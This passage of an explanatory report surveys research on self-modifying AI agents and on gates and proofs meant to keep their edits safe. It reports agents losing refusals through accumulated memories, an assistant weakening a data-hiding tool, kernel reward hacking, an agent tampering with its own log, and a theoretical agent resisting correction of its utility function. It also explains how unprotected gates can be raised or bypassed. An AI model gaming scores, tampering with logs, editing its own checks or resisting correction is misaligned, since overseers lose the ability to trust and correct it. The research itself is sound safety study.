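| Model (Absolute-Zero, 7B) | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 64.8% → 74.4% (maths) |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 46.0% → 60.0% (SWE-bench) |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 81.6% → 93.3% (programming) |

None of the remedies the researchers tried restored the original level of safety. They trained the model on 1,000 additional safe examples. For memory, they told the agent to treat past experience as reference material and decide independently, which left its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks unchanged. For the workflow, they told the model to avoid unsafe answers when combining attempts, but they could only do this because they had already found the step causing the problem. They also proposed scanning new tools for flaws and checking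 them again at each reuse, but did not test this.

### Why harmless experience can do this

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on seven models all carried out more harmful requests after building up memories from harmless tasks only. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for instance, the rate on a set of harmful browser tasks rose from 17% to 22%. To test whether the memories were just making the prompt longer and distracting the model from its safety training, the researchers replaced them with extra instructions of the same length. The rate stayed at 17%, so the content of the memories matters. The researchers attribute the effect to memories that describe how to finish a task and hardly ever when to stop. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe, and none of the models returned to its starting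 level.

In the household tasks, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe cases arose because the memories helped the agent format its commands correctly, not because it had become less cautious. These agents had apparently been willing to do the harmful task before but had failed at it.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared a self-modifying personal assistant with a twin that could not change. The self-modifying assistant completed 47.2% of the later tasks and its twin 35.7%, but it also violated a safety condition on 43.9% of them, while the twin never did. The safety gap is this large because the researchers had searched for tasks that the twin handled safely and the self-modifying assistant did not. Across all the tasks they tried during the search, the failure rate was 32% for the self-modifying assistant and 24% for the twin. Only the self-modifying assistant failed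 in 514 cases and only the twin in 242, so self-modification made things worse on balance. Even these figures probably overstate the harm, since the researchers were looking for tasks that would reveal it.

Edits to tools and skills caused the most failures in the selected tasks, 55.8% compared with 38.8% for operating instructions and 37.1% for memory. One assistant took a tool that hid sensitive details by default and rewrote it to hide them only on request. An edit like this is hard to catch later because the assistant's reasoning can look sensible until it runs the tool.

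### Edits that pass one at a time

One safeguard is to test each edit for side effects before keeping it. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. After a failure, the agent writes a new rule for itself. Where possible, software that the agent cannot edit then replays up to three failed sessions and up to two that scored well on at least one measure. The rule must raise the score that prompted it by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, and no measure may fall by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

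The researchers ran the system with four models on three benchmarks. Replay accepted 420 of the 803 rules the agent proposed and rejected the other 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 failed to fix the problem that had prompted them, and 211 fixed it but damaged protected behaviour. These 211 made up a third of the 631 rules that fixed their intended problem. A loop that checked only whether an edit had solved its problem would have kept them all.

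The count of 211 could be too high or too low. An agent can behave differently each time it runs, and nobody checked whether a second replay would give the same verdict. A full round compares about four measures in each of five sessions, or 20 scores. If each score independently had a 5% chance of falling by 0.05 or more through chance alone, the gate would reject 64% of harmless rules. The gate can also miss harm, because two protected cases are very few. If a rule breaks 5% of the things an agent could previously do, testing two randomly chosen cases will reveal the damage only about 10% of the time. Some of the accepted rules therefore probably did undetected harm.

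Even if each rule passes individually, the whole set may not work. On AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, the researchers compared GPT-5.6 Luna with and without the system as its rules accumulated. The version with rules scored 0.017 higher in the first quarter of the tasks, 0.009 higher in the second and 0.006 higher in the third, but 0.016 lower in the last. Meanwhile, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70.

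Tayebati and colleagues suggest two causes, which their data cannot separate. The first is that rules may conflict. "Always confirm before sending a message" and "never interrupt the user during a task" each make sense, but an agent cannot follow both. Seventy rules form 2,415 pairs, and testing one new rule against five old sessions will exercise very few of them. The second is that a long list of rules competes for the model's attention. Each rule might then do very little harm. The total fall of 0.033, spread over 57 additional rules, is about 0.0006 per rule, and the gate reacts only to a drop of 0.05.

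A second check, which replayed the system's stored cases under the full set of rules, also missed the decline. It covered only sessions in which something had already gone wrong, and it looked for a large drop in a single case, but the decline was made up of small losses over many tasks. A replay may also fail to reproduce which rules the agent would look up in live work.

The decline appeared clearly in only one of the five setups for which the paper reports such figures, so it is not a general result. GPT-5.6 Terra kept its advantage on the same benchmark as its rules grew from 10 to 47. A trend as strong as Luna's would arise by chance in about one in 45 tests, so the probability of seeing at least one such trend in five tests is around 10%. Over whole runs, the agents with the system scored higher in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were statistically clear. The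 researchers did not run the same system without the gate, so it is unknown how much of the benefit comes from rejecting bad rules.

### A lineage that cheated less

What the score leaves out can improve as well as decay. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a case of improvement in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code of an agent that does machine-learning research. In an eight-day run, it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

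The researchers then tested three versions for reward hacking on KernelBench, which they had not used in the selection. As in the group's earlier study, the agents saw only how fast each kernel (a small graphics program) ran in isolation. There were 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program. The researchers counted a pair as hacking if the kernel had looked more than 2% faster but then crashed in real training or kept less than half of its speed-up.

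| Version | Reward hacking | Approximate number of pairs (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| After 47 steps | 39% | 15 |
| After 85 steps | 32% | 12 |
| Agent built by the company's engineers | 39% | 15 |

In the earlier study, hacking became more common the longer an agent searched. Here every version had the same 20 steps per kernel, but the agent itself changed. The fall of 23 points is about twice its standard error if the pairs are independent, which they probably aren't entirely, and it comes from a single lineage. The rate could also have fallen because later versions found fewer speed-ups, since the definition only counts a kernel as hacking if it is faster in isolation. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that selection by score always makes agents less honest.

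Srikanth and colleagues say that their figures do not identify which rewrites produced the change. The most plausible explanation for the change is how the system chose rewrites. The agent being rewritten saw only a public score, while the system accepted or rejected each rewrite by a private grade on hidden data. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current version on the public score. A loop that selected rewrites by the public score might have kept them, along with any habit of chasing visible gains. The private grade measured whether good visible results held up elsewhere, which is closely related to hacking on kernels, though it never measured that hacking itself.

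Some of the rewrites may have contributed directly. The final version adds a reminder to every coding prompt that a hidden test will score the solution and that robust approaches are better. It also has a rule for avoiding lucky high scores. When the researchers replayed that rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose, so it cannot explain the improvement. A third change repaired a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. The repair seems legitimate, but it means that the agent's edits could affect how its work was scored, so the private grade was less isolated than the design suggests.

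### Why drift can go either way

An equation that the geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s helps to make sense of these opposite results. Let $z_i$ be some property of version $i$ that the score leaves out, such as how often it refuses malicious requests, and let $w_i$ be the number of children it leaves. From one generation to the next, the average of $z$ changes by

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{E[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w},$$

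where $\bar w$ is the average number of children and $\Delta z_i$ is the average difference between version $i$'s children and version $i$ itself. The first term is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of the edits, whichever versions the system selects.

Suppose two of four versions still have a safeguard and leave one child each, while the two without it leave three each. If the children are exact copies, selection alone lowers the share with the safeguard from 50% to 25%. If edits also remove the safeguard from a tenth of the children that would have inherited it, the share falls to 22.5%. If the versions with the safeguard had instead left three children each and the others one, selection would have raised the share to 75% without anyone measuring the safeguard.

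In AIDE², selection probably worked in the designers' favour, because agents whose results held up on hidden data received better grades. SE-Agent's memory experiment had no competing versions to select from, so the change came from what the agent wrote down, and its lessons were about completing tasks. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that agents that stored their refusals of harmful tasks lost less of their caution, but also began to refuse harmless requests.

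The studies also measured different things. Nobody tested whether the later versions of AIDE² still refused malicious requests, or whether SE-Agent's lessons made it more likely to cheat on kernel tasks. The same lineage could become more honest about its results while also becoming more likely to comply with malicious requests.

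## What can be proved about a change before it is made

Tests can expose a bad edit only in the cases they cover. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), instead requires a mathematical proof before each edit.

### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs. One works on its task, and the other searches for proofs about the machine itself. The proof searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements taken as given. These describe the hardware, the starting code, how the environment may respond, and a utility function $u$, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a possible rewrite of the machine's code, together with a proof of the following target theorem.

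$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now}) \;>\; u(\text{keep the current code and go on searching})$$

This is a demanding test because it compares switching now with continuing to search. Suppose the current code would yield a utility of 100 if it never changed, and a rewrite would yield 110. If the machine could expect 120 by searching a little longer, the target theorem is false and the machine cannot make the rewrite yet. Schmidhuber therefore describes any rewrite that passes this test as globally optimal, relative to the utility function, the axioms and the proof searcher, provided the axioms are consistent. The proof also covers later rewrites, because the value of switching depends on everything the new code does afterwards, including how it changes itself.

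Proofs that a change will be an improvement are rarely available in practice. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove within its limits of time and memory. Schmidhuber is not worried by this, since people could not prove those improvements either, but people often adopt unproved improvements after trying them out.

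The axioms are probably the bigger problem. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth a moment's work. But to prove that a new file editor will help a coding agent fix more bugs, the machine would need axioms about which bugs people will report and how a language model with billions of learned numbers will respond to the editor's output. Nobody knows how to write those axioms, and better proof-finding software does not supply them. Axioms may contain probabilities, but then the proof is only as reliable as those probabilities. For this reason, the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its edits instead of proving them, and *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical certificate.

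A proof would rule out luck as the reason a change scores well, but even a flawless proof concerns only $u$ and does not cover anything the designers left out of it. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one action as fast as possible, and there it may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. Similarly, an office mail filter whose $u$ counts only complaints might correctly prove that it should delete everything from unknown senders.

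### Which utility function judges the future

A Gödel machine may rewrite its utility function too, but only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows why that condition matters. At every step, its agents choose an ordinary action and the next version of themselves, which may have a new policy or utility function. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ again discounts later steps. The paper always measures performance by the original utility function.

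In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, good play earns 0.5 per step on average, and arbitrary moves earn 0.1. A constant reward of $r$ per step is then worth $r/(1-0.9)=10r$ in total. The table shows how three kinds of agent would value the steps after the rewrite.

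| Agent | Utility function applied to the future | Policy expected to act in the future | Value with the rewrite | Value without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The current one | The future one | 1 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites itself because its future self will rate every chess position as perfect. The ignorant agent leaves self-modification out of its predictions, so it expects to keep playing good chess either way. It is indifferent to the rewrite and might make it by accident. The realistic agent predicts that its successor will no longer care which move it makes, and it counts the resulting defeats as bad.

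Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent never makes a harmful rewrite, as measured by the original utility function. Suppose an agent that acts optimally is considering a successor that would choose a worse action in some situation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so it expects less utility from this successor than from an unchanged version, and does not choose it. The next version therefore also acts optimally, and the same argument applies to the version after that.

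The proof makes the strong assumptions that the agent maximises perfectly, knows what each rewrite will do, and has a utility function and beliefs about the world that don't depend on the rewrites. Under these assumptions, the designers don't have to penalise self-modification, so the agent can still make harmless changes such as speeding up its code.

The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with the chess program. A realistic agent won't replace its utility function, but it might alter the program to report wins that never happened. Version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine tampered with its log in a similar way.

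Current systems are not utility maximisers of this kind, but their designers face a similar choice. The Atari agents that wrote their own tests were close to the hedonistic case, whereas the Red Queen Gödel Machine's fixed anchor prevents a new evaluator from being selected because it rates itself highly.

This stability protects good and bad utility functions equally. Suppose the office manager notices the missing mail and wants to install a corrected utility function, which would return the filter to readable rules and three complaints a week instead of two. A realistic agent would judge the correction by the old function, count the extra complaint as a loss, and prevent the change if it could. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an agent designed to learn its utility function gradually would have an incentive to rewrite itself to stop learning.

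This is hard to fix by adding a penalty for resistance. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an agent with penalties for manipulation and deception would still have a reason to resist correction, and would look for ways to do so that fall outside the technical definitions of those words.

### When the agent makes small mistakes

No real system maximises perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but lets the agent's first choice fall short of the best one by up to $\varepsilon$ in expected value. That choice includes the next version of the agent, so a small mistake now can produce a much worse agent later.

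Say that the rewrites lead to a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$, compared with what the original version would have achieved from that point. At step 1, the agent discounts this loss to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. A mistake of that size is within the agent's margin of error as long as $\gamma^{t-1}\delta\le\varepsilon$. The loss can also never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that anyone could earn. The expected loss at step $t$ is therefore at most

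$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the maximum value is 10. An agent with $\varepsilon=0.1$ starts within 1% of that maximum. The bound on its loss rises to 0.29 after 10 steps, 0.82 after 20, and 2.4 after 30. After 44 steps the bound reaches 10, so the agent could have lost all the value available. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent whose loss comes close to this bound.

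The loss from mistaken knowledge, by contrast, does not keep growing. If the agent maximises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.05 per step, it loses at most $2\times0.05/(1-0.9)=1$, however long it runs and whether or not it can modify itself. This is because it never chooses a successor that looks worse by its own nearly correct utility function. The loss can still be large, though. If the agent's beliefs about the environment are off by 5%, the corresponding bound is about 6.2 out of 10.

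These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every such agent to decline this fast. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent along the way and that it can make any modification at any time. The decline comes from discounting, because an agent that gives little weight to the distant future can do great damage there while barely lowering the total utility it calculates.

Their analysis also suggests a way to limit the damage. If the agent's choice in a later situation is still within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible one, its rewrites have made it worse there by at most $\varepsilon$. So it helps to hold every version to the original standard, as the Atari study's sealed audit did, and not just to check that each is nearly as good as the one before.

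### Trusting a successor without predicting it

A realistic agent needs to know what its successor will do, which is difficult when the successor is more capable. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* points out that a parent cannot work out a smarter successor's action in every scenario, because a parent that could do so would be at least as smart as the successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Vingean reflection means reasoning about such a successor in general terms, without predicting its exact actions.

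*Vingean reflection*, an article on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe its moves would be aimed at winning. A system can therefore have low predictability, in this report's sense, and still justify confidence about the result. The programmers could not be certain of a win, as Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov the year before.

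This carries over only partly to a coding agent that rewrites itself. Deep Blue's programmers had written its search procedure, and winning at chess has an exact definition, so the metric and the intended goal were the same. A coding agent's harness is readable, but most of its decisions come from a language model whose workings nobody can read in the same way. The agent's metric may also differ from the intended goal, so good reason to expect a high score from the next version is not enough reason to expect useful software.

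How much can be proved also depends on the system's task. The MIRI agenda contrasts a military drone with an artificial general that runs a whole war. Engineers might be able to prove that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general has far more freedom to come up with strategies that nobody considered when writing the rules.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A parent that relies on formal proof reasons in general terms by proving something about every action its successor might take. Suppose both use the same formal system $T$, which consists of axioms and rules of proof. The successor will take an action $a$ only after proving in $T$ that $a$ is safe, written $S(a)$. Because the parent can't predict which actions will come up, it would have to prove, for every $a$, that if $T$ proves $S(a)$, then $a$ is safe.

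$$\Box S(a)\rightarrow S(a)$$

The box means "$T$ proves that", so the formula reads "if $T$ proves that $a$ is safe, then $a$ is safe". In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff pointed out that a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 generally prevents the parent from proving this formula, even though the parent already relies on $T$ for its own decisions. They called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

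Löb's theorem applies to any standard formal system $T$ that includes ordinary arithmetic. For every statement $\varphi$, if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$, where $\Box\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is provable in $T$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$.

Let $a$ be the action of deleting a company's customer database. If the parent can prove in $T$ that $\Box S(a)\rightarrow S(a)$, then by Löb's theorem $T$ also proves $S(a)$, and the successor can find that proof and delete the database. A parent that could prove the trust formula for every action would therefore be using a system that proves every action safe. If $T$ is reliable, the parent can prove the formula only for actions it could have proved safe directly, so the formula does not help with actions it has not foreseen.

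The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent, in $T$, to $\Box\psi\rightarrow\varphi$. The sentence $\psi$ means "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists.

1. $T$ proves that $\psi$ implies $\Box\psi\rightarrow\varphi$. It can also reason about its own proofs, so it proves $\Box\psi\rightarrow(\Box\Box\psi\rightarrow\Box\varphi)$.
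2. $T$ proves $\Box\psi\rightarrow\Box\Box\psi$, which means that anything provable is provably provable. Together with step 1, this gives $\Box\psi\rightarrow\Box\varphi$.
3. By assumption, $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$. It therefore proves $\Box\psi\rightarrow\varphi$.
4. The formula in step 3 is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ has proved $\psi$. It can then also prove $\Box\psi$.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give $\varphi$.

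Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency is a special case where $\varphi$ is a falsehood such as $0=1$.

One way round the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker proof system. A strong system can prove that a suitably weaker one is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. But each successor must then give its own successor a still weaker system. If the parent starts ten levels above the weakest system, this can be done only ten times.

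Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, changes the conditions under which a machine may act. He notes that Löb's theorem stops a machine from trusting another agent even when it knows that the agent reasons correctly. His solution extends arithmetic with a notion of assertibility, which means roughly that there are good grounds for asserting a statement. Such a system can in effect verify its own soundness, as long as its arithmetic is sound. People could then permit a machine to act on statements it has shown to be assertible, but they would have to make the step from "assertible" to "true" themselves.

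A third approach changes the logic so that the five steps above no longer work. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which much of game theory relies, become inconsistent once they contain self-referring sentences like $\psi$. It proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency. An agent might also reason with probabilities and need only high confidence in its successor. According to the MIRI agenda, however, many of the same obstacles reappear in early versions of probabilistic logic, and the solutions so far are partial.

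The simplest solution is to keep a checker that no version of the system may edit. Before each action, the successor submits a proof that the action is safe, and the checker verifies it. The parent therefore never has to prove anything about all of the successor's future proofs at once, but the system cannot improve the checker.

Researchers disagree about how much the obstacle matters in practice. Engineers routinely prove facts about programs, and none of the systems described so far is close to having to prove its successor trustworthy. The argument for taking the obstacle seriously is that small risks add up over many edits. If a system makes a billion edits, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is 63%. Ordinary testing cannot establish error rates that low, though proof perhaps could. This is a reason to use proof, but the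 Löbian obstacle arises only if the system can also replace the proof checker, so a design with a fixed checker mostly avoids it.

### What no general checker can decide

Even a fixed checker has limits. Some properties depend only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, such as "never puts an invoice in the spam folder" or "performs better than the current version". A theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 shows that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can always finish and give the correct answer for every program.

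*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers an acceptance rule that examines the current program and a candidate, and always decides whether to accept the candidate. The rule is sound if it never accepts a candidate that is no improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. The paper proves that no such rule can be both sound and complete for all programs.

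Under a very simple measure of quality, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and scores 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0 on that input. The candidate runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it.

- If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0. It is no improvement, so the gate is not sound.
- If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1. It is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

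Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old and that this first result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. The construction is still useful because the candidate is an idealised version of an agent that learns to exploit its evaluator. Hiding the gate would make such a candidate harder to find, but it would still exist.

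Random decisions do not help. If a gate uses coin tosses and is wrong at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority answer. That program would be a perfect gate, which cannot exist. Asking only for one good candidate from a list does not help either. The list could contain one program that outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and otherwise only copies of the current program. The search would then either pick a program that is no improvement or miss the only one that is.

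These results concern gates that must be right about every possible program. A gate that may reject good edits can easily be sound. The Gödel machine is an extreme example, since it rejects every edit it cannot prove beneficial. Another option is to run each of a finite number of candidates for a fixed time on fixed tests. The gate can then always determine which of them score higher, but the guarantee covers only that limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the limited score and lowers the true one. Something similar could happen to a coding agent if each version passed one more ten-minute test and failed on a few more week-long jobs.

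Engineers can also limit what the edits may contain, because Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about a restricted class of programs. Suppose the mail filter may change only a list of rules, each of the form "if the sender or subject matches this, move the message to that folder". The format has no command for deleting anything. If the program that applies the rules is correct and never changes, the office manager knows that no future version will delete a message, whatever the rules are. The guarantee covers only deletion, so a rule could still move every invoice to a folder that nobody opens. The restriction also excludes any improvement that does not fit the format.

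Alternatively, a system can be free to change its methods while a fixed checker verifies its results. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that proves mathematical theorems and rewrites its own tools and workflow. A theorem counts as proved only if a trusted copy of Lean, a program that checks proofs, verifies the proof again. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, even when the proof was extremely hard to find. The agent can therefore change how it looks for proofs without being able to fake a success, as long as it cannot alter the trusted copy or its recorded results.

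However, Lean checks the theorems, not the agent's edits to itself. An edit that made the agent ten times slower, or caused it to delete files, could still leave every finished proof valid. The method also needs an exact statement of what counts as success, which most tasks outside mathematics lack.

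## How growing flexibility weakens statistical guarantees

Without an exact definition of success, designers have to judge an edit by how well the edited program does on examples. They can still get a weaker, statistical guarantee that a program which does well on enough examples will probably do about as well on new ones. A more flexible program needs more examples for the same guarantee, and a self-modifying system can make itself more flexible.

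### What a sample can guarantee

Suppose a mail filter learns to spot spam by counting links. It uses a sample of messages that people have labelled to pick a rule from a fixed class $H$, such as all rules of the form "spam if the message has at least $k$ links". The risk of a rule $h$, written $R(h)$, is its error rate on all the mail the filter might receive. Nobody can observe this directly, so the filter relies on the rule's error rate on the sample, $\hat R(h)$.

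In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of success for such a learner, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In its general form, a class is PAC-learnable if, for any error allowance $\varepsilon$ and any failure probability $\delta$, some sample size is large enough that the chosen rule $\hat h$ satisfies

$$P\Big[R(\hat h)\;\le\;\inf_{h\in H}R(h)+\varepsilon\Big]\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

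The rule is only approximately correct because its risk may exceed the lowest in the class by up to $\varepsilon$, and only probably so because the sample may be unrepresentative. The guarantee is distribution-free because the same sample size must work for any distribution of mail.

Whether a class is learnable in this sense depends on its capacity. The usual measure is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. The link-counting rules can label any one message either way. But if one message has two links and another has five, no threshold marks only the first as spam, so the VC dimension is 1. Rules of the form "spam if the number of links is between $a$ and $b$" have a VC dimension of 2, because given three messages with different numbers of links, they cannot mark the ones with the fewest and most links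 as spam without also marking the middle one.

A class is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. To see why an infinite VC dimension prevents learning, suppose the class can label $2m$ messages in every possible way and the filter has seen $m$ of them. Every labelling of the other $m$ is still possible. If coin tosses decided the labels, the filter would get half of the unseen messages wrong on average, or 25% of all $2m$, even though some rule in the class makes no mistakes. If the VC dimension is infinite, this can happen at any sample size.

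If the capacity is at most $K$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error rate on $n$ cases is within

$$\varepsilon\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the true risk, up to a constant factor. This holds for every rule in the class at once, so it also holds for whichever rule the learner picks after seeing the data.

### Every model the system could reach

All of this assumes that the class stays the same. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, study a system that can change it. The system makes an edit whenever it can prove that the edit raises its utility immediately, whereas a Gödel machine's proof has to cover the rest of its lifetime. An edit can raise performance now while removing the conditions that make learning from limited data reliable, which is the tension in the title.

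One example is a classifier that separates two groups with a polynomial whose degree it can raise. With a single input, a polynomial of degree $k$ changes sign at most $k$ times, so its capacity is $k+1$. Raising the degree never makes the best fit to the data worse, because the new term can have a coefficient of zero. A system that accepts any edit that fits at least as well can therefore keep raising the degree forever. With 150 examples at different input values, degree 149 is enough to reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, and the system would still accept an increase to degree 150.

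Wang and colleagues consider the set of all rules in every class that the system could reach through edits it would accept. They prove that distribution-free learning remains possible if and only if this set has finite capacity. In that case, the bound above covers every version the system might become. If the capacity is infinite, no sample size is large enough for all of them.

An earlier version of the theorem limited only the capacity of each class separately, which is not enough. For example, each version of a coding agent could be a finished filter program with nothing left to adjust. Each version then contains one rule, so its capacity is 0. But the edits choose among programs that together can produce any labelling. The loop of edits is therefore itself a learner, and its flexibility must be limited too.

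### Two gates and their price

To keep the reachable set bounded, Wang and colleagues propose accepting a new version only if it belongs to a family of models whose capacity is at most $K$ and its error rate on a separate validation set $V$ falls far enough.

$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}})\;\le\;\hat R_V(h_{\text{old}})-(2\varepsilon+\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement that the designers want. The $2\varepsilon$ is there because the new version's measured error may be too low by $\varepsilon$ and the old version's too high by $\varepsilon$. As long as the bound holds,

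$$R(h_{\text{new}})\;\le\;\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}})+\varepsilon\;\le\;\hat R_V(h_{\text{old}})-\varepsilon-\tau\;\le\;R(h_{\text{old}})-\tau,$$

so every accepted edit lowers the true risk by at least $\tau$. The system can reuse the same validation cases for any number of edits, because the bound covers the whole family at once. This removes the problem of luck in choosing among many versions, provided that the designers fix the family and the thresholds before looking at the validation cases.

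As flexibility grows, an edit must show a larger gain. The table lists this threshold, $2\varepsilon$, in percentage points at 95% confidence, with the unknown constant set to 1.

| Validation cases | Required gain, capacity 10 | Required gain, capacity 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 102 (impossible) | 287 (impossible) |
| 200 | 51 | 144 (impossible) |
| 1,000 | 23 | 64 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 14 |
| 130,000 | 2 | 6 |

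With 1,000 cases and a capacity of 10, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.11 and an edit must gain 23 points plus $\tau$ to pass. A system that starts with an error rate of 40% could pass at most one such edit, and an edit that really improved it by 10 points would normally fail. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its leading agents on 200 tasks and gained 30 points on SWE-bench over its whole run. With that many tasks, a single edit would need to gain 51. The guarantee therefore protects a small system mostly by stopping it from changing. More data helps slowly, because halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many cases.

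The margin $\tau$ also limits how many edits the system can make. If a system starts at 40% error and the best model in the family has 10%, a margin of 1 point allows at most 30 edits in total, even with unlimited data.

Wang and colleagues also ran the polynomial example, with 150 training cases and 60 validation cases. The two-gate system finished with a test error of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for a system that accepted every increase in degree that didn't worsen its fit to the training data. The researchers had flipped 35% of the labels at random, so no model could be expected to do much better than 0.350.

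This experiment is a weak test of the theorem. With a constant of 1 and the experiment's cap of 31, $2\varepsilon$ would have been about 150 points and no edit could have passed. The researchers set the constant to 0.10, which makes $\varepsilon$ about 7.5 points. That is too small, because $\varepsilon$ is supposed to cover every model in the family 95% of the time. On 60 cases, even a single fixed model with a true error of 40% would have a measured error that is off by more than 7.5 points nearly a quarter of the time. The cap may also have had no effect, because with one input a capacity of 31 corresponds to degree 30, the highest degree in the experiment. The result does support the familiar advice to check edits on data that the system did not train on.

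### Who can edit the gate

The gates are no use if the system can rewrite them. Suppose an edit gives the mail filter a real improvement of 30 points and also raises the capacity cap from 10 to 10,000. The new version's rules are still simple, so the edit passes both gates, and from then on there is practically no cap. Wang and colleagues concede that their guarantee holds only if the gate cannot change, or if every permitted edit to the gate preserves the cap. But the second option requires another gate to decide which edits preserve the cap, and that gate must be protected too.

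Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoids this regress in principle, because its proofs also cover later edits. A validation set cannot do this because it measures only how well the new version performs now, and two versions with identical scores may later accept quite different edits. In practice, the gate must be kept where the system cannot edit it, like the sealed outside check in the Atari study.

### How far the theory applies

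Even a protected gate depends on assumptions that self-modifying systems often break. The training and validation cases must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, but spammers change their messages when a filter improves, and a coding agent may choose its own training material. Wang and colleagues allow a system to collect more independent cases, or to drop some at random without regard to their labels. The guarantee can fail if the system selects cases by their labels or by the validation results and nobody corrects for the selection.

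The bounds are also very loose for neural networks. Wang and colleagues give the capacity of a common type of network with $W$ weights as roughly $W\log W$. A network with a million weights, tiny by current standards, has a capacity of about 14 million, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would require 1.4 billion validation cases. Yet far larger networks often do well on new data. The bound has to cover the worst possible distribution, and real data is seldom that bad. Infinite capacity means that no sample size works for every distribution, but a system may still do well on the one it is used on.

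Wang and colleagues reply that a single oversized model may be fine, but that a system which expands itself over hundreds of edits accumulates risk. This is plausible, but their evidence is the polynomial experiment, and networks don't overfit in the same way as polynomials. Wang and colleagues also suggest practical stand-ins for capacity that are easy to count, such as the number of functions in an agent's tool library. However, the guarantee needs a proven upper limit on the capacity of everything the system could reach, and the size of a tool library doesn't obviously provide one.

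A more basic limit is that "true risk" means only the expected error under the loss the designers chose. Capping capacity does not help, because a rule that deletes everything from unknown senders is simpler than the twenty readable rules it would replace, and so would easily fit under the cap.

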